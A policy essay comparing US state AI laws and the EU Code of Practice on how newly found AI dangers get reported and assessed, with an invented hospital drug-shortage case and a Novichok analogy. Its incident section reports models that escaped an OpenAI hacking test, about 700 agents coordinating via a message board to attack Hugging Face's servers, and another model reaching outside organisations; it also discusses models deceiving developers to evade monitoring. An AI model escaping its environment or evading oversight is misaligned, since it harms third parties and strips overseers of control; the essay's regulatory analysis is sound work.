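People will discover dangers that nobody foresaw when these texts were drafted. How soon a developer must assess such a danger depends on who learns of it and who has the power to act.

In an invented case, several hospitals let copies of one model buy their medicines and exchange messages about supplies with other hospitals. Whenever one copy mentions a possible shortage, the other copies order extra stock, which causes a real shortage. One weekend they buy up a region's supply of a heart drug. Pharmacists find more in time and nobody is hurt, but the developer's analysts estimate that a longer shortage could kill 90 people.

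This pathway falls outside the three-part state list. The model doesn't help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit a listed crime, and it arguably stays under its users' control, because the hospitals allowed both the purchases and the messages. Under the EU Code, the shortage could belong on the signatory's list of further risks.

### Learning about a danger from incidents

Companies know much more than governments about their models and may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that mandatory incident reports help governments learn more of what companies know, and that real incidents can settle disagreements about which risks matter. Reports are especially useful under a closed list because a legislature can learn from them what the list leaves out, but only if companies must also report incidents that fall outside it.

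The state laws cover slightly more, because developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" and two of them do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Critical safety incident | What else must be true | Depends on the catastrophic risk definition? | Nearest equivalent in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Someone dies or is injured | No | A serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt |
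| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The risk met the definition | Yes | Death or serious harm by any route |
| Loss of control of a model | Someone dies or is injured | No | Death or serious harm by any route |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | No separate category |

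The entry on catastrophic risk is ambiguous. If an unsupervised cyberattack killed five people but could have killed 60, the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had come about and caused harm. A developer would reply that the harm itself has to pass the threshold.

The two entries that do not depend on the definition could bring a new pathway to a state's attention after a single injury, but they do require an injury. The drug shortage injured nobody, so the developer has nothing to report. Even if a patient had died, neither law defines "loss of control", so the developer could say that it never lost control, because hospital staff could have cancelled the orders at any time.

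Under the European Commission's chapter, a signatory would have to report that patient's death however it came about. Signatories also have 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company might therefore have to report a serious case of discrimination even if it had decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

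The initial report must describe the chain of events that led to the harm. Later reports must add a root cause analysis and any related patterns found through monitoring, which can include data on near misses. But providers don't have to report a near miss on its own, so the AI Office might not hear about the weekend shortage either.

#### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested both systems. During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

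At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the state reporting laws covered the breach.

Deception is probably the closest fit. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but not an escape, so the exception for tests might not apply. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Seven hundred agents attacking another company without instructions is some evidence of higher risk, but not of deception.

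OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe. The AI Act may not have required one, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training firm. One possible reason is that the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail.

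Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The Anthropic case involved a model that gained access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents.

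By November the Commission was asking both companies for more information, including how many incidents there were and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about risk assessments is the most useful for discovering new pathways, because a company answering it has to say what it will now look for. California's office has no express power to ask companies that question.

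The breach also shows a limit of developers' reporting duties. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, and here the victim knew first. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, but its office does not have to review those reports. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and social media, and to tell customers how to report incidents.

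### California needs a new statute

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The drug shortage was not a critical safety incident, so the report would not have to mention it, even if newspapers had covered it.

The California Department of Technology's annual review does not fill this gap, because SB 53 limits the review to which models and developers the law should cover. The department could mention the drug shortage as background, but it has no duty to assess whether the list of dangers is still adequate.

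The legislature would therefore have to amend the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect just under a year later. California can make an urgent law effective as soon as the governor signs it, but only if two-thirds of each house votes for it. New York and Illinois would each have to pass their own amendment, and until they did, the three definitions would no longer match.

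*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, offers a case for this slow route. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too early risks entrenching ineffective rules. On this view, the legislature should revisit the subject once it knows more. The report also says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Otherwise, the legislature could be waiting for evidence that nobody is required to provide.

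A dramatic incident can speed up changes to the law. By late August, after a hack, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But an amendment prompted by a hack will probably deal with hacking. A near miss in hospital purchasing, with no victims and no well-known company complaining, is much less likely to produce a bill.

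### New York can recommend more, but not add to the list

New York's office has a broader mandate. Its annual reports, which start on 1 January 2028, must include any recommended updates to the RAISE Act. Under the New York State Legislature's amendment, these can concern any part of the Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The reports must also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could describe the drug shortage even though no developer had to report it.

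The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both houses and the senior members of two committees. None of them has to act on it. If the office learned of the shortage in early 2027, it might not publish a recommendation until the following January, and a bill would take more time.

The office's general power to make rules does not give it an easy way to expand the definition, because the definition has no words such as "or similar conduct" for a rule to build on. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A rule that added hoarding medicines as a fourth kind of conduct would be vulnerable to challenge on the same ground.

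The office can do more through interpretation. It could issue a rule saying, for example, that a model evades its user's control when it keeps making purchases that it has reason to think the user would stop. That might cover the drug shortage if the copies had noticed that they were causing it. A developer could challenge this reading in court and reasonably argue that a hospital that can cancel every order is still in control. But the rule would at least make developers think about the case before a court decided it.

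### The EU Code starts a new search

A signatory of the Code can respond to a newly discovered danger without waiting for a legislature or a regulator. The weekend shortage was probably a near miss, like the ignored alarm in the steelworks example, so the signatory must consider it when identifying risks.

How soon the company must act depends on how much the near miss weakens its earlier conclusions. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, it must repeat the full assessment process and update its report to the AI Office. The Code requires this within "a reasonable amount of time" but sets no fixed deadline.

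A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for example if a model's capabilities and uses have not changed. It must also review its safety framework every year, or sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The review must consider how customers are likely to use the models over the next year, so a company that expected more hospitals to automate their purchasing would have to include that.

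Monitoring is important for this pathway because a test of one copy in a simulated pharmacy would find nothing wrong. The trouble starts only when many copies react to one another. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained to signatories in July 2026 how companies can use data on customers' use of a model to assess systemic risk. A developer that looked at orders across all its hospital customers could see the pattern within days, if its contracts and privacy rules allowed it.

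Once the shortage is on the list of candidates, it has to pass the filter. The Code lists poor coordination between models as a possible source of risk, which fits the shortage well. The signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, since older ordering software can also overreact to a rumour. A pharmacist might answer that older software could not persuade other hospitals to buy. If the signatory rejects the risk, the new search ends.

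Other companies may have models with the same flaw. A signatory must consider near misses involving similar models, but it may never hear about one that a rival did not disclose. A warning from the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of independent experts would solve this by putting the drug shortage on every signatory's list of candidates, without any change to the Code. The panel can also formally alert the office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

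#### Adding a fifth named risk

Only a revision of the Code could require every signatory to assess a newly discovered danger. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code was published in July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027.

No review appears to have started by late November 2026. In an account of that month's meetings of the AI Act's advisory bodies, Uuk mentions updates on enforcement and a presentation on new capabilities and incidents, but no revision of the Code. The presentation could still help prepare a revision.

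Besides a regular review, the chairs who led the drafting had asked for a way to make emergency updates that take effect immediately, for use only in very rare cases, and for continuous guidance from the AI Office between reviews. Guidance is more practical than an emergency update for a danger like the drug shortage. The office could say that it expects signatories with hospital customers to assess the risk, and a company that disagreed would have to explain why.

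### What happened when chemical weapons lists fell behind

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general definition with lists of particular chemicals, called schedules, and someone has used a weapon that was not on them. The definition covers any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as medicine or industry and keeps types and amounts consistent with that purpose. Scheduled chemicals are subject to the strictest rules on declarations by governments and inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them, but under lighter rules.

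The original schedules did not name Novichok nerve agents, although a Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed their existence in 1992. In March 2018 attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after contact with a discarded bottle of the agent.

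The general definition already covered the attack, so Britain could call the agent a chemical weapon without a new rule. OPCW experts came at Britain's request and confirmed what the substance was. A government that held the agent as a weapon already had to declare it. But inspectors had no routine programme for checking on these agents, because the schedules did not name them.

In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, their first addition, and the change took effect in June 2020. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the new entries. The OPCW found that the agent was not on the schedules, but the treaty's general definition covered that attack too.

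The EU Code likewise combines a general definition with a short list. The drug shortage could be in the same position as Novichoks before 2020, because the definition may cover it but no signatory has a standard test for it. The state laws resemble a treaty with schedules but no general definition, which would not have covered the Novichok used in Salisbury at the time of the attack.

The comparison supports only a limited lesson about coverage and routine checking. It does not show that earlier listing would have prevented the attack, because a government prepared to use a secret nerve agent might well hide it from inspectors. The Convention also bans weapons based on their intended use, whereas nobody intended the drug shortage, and the developer may not even know that it can happen.

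The Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its schedules, and a death and worldwide publicity gave its members reason to act quickly. They still took 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to agree on the new entries, which took effect about six months later.
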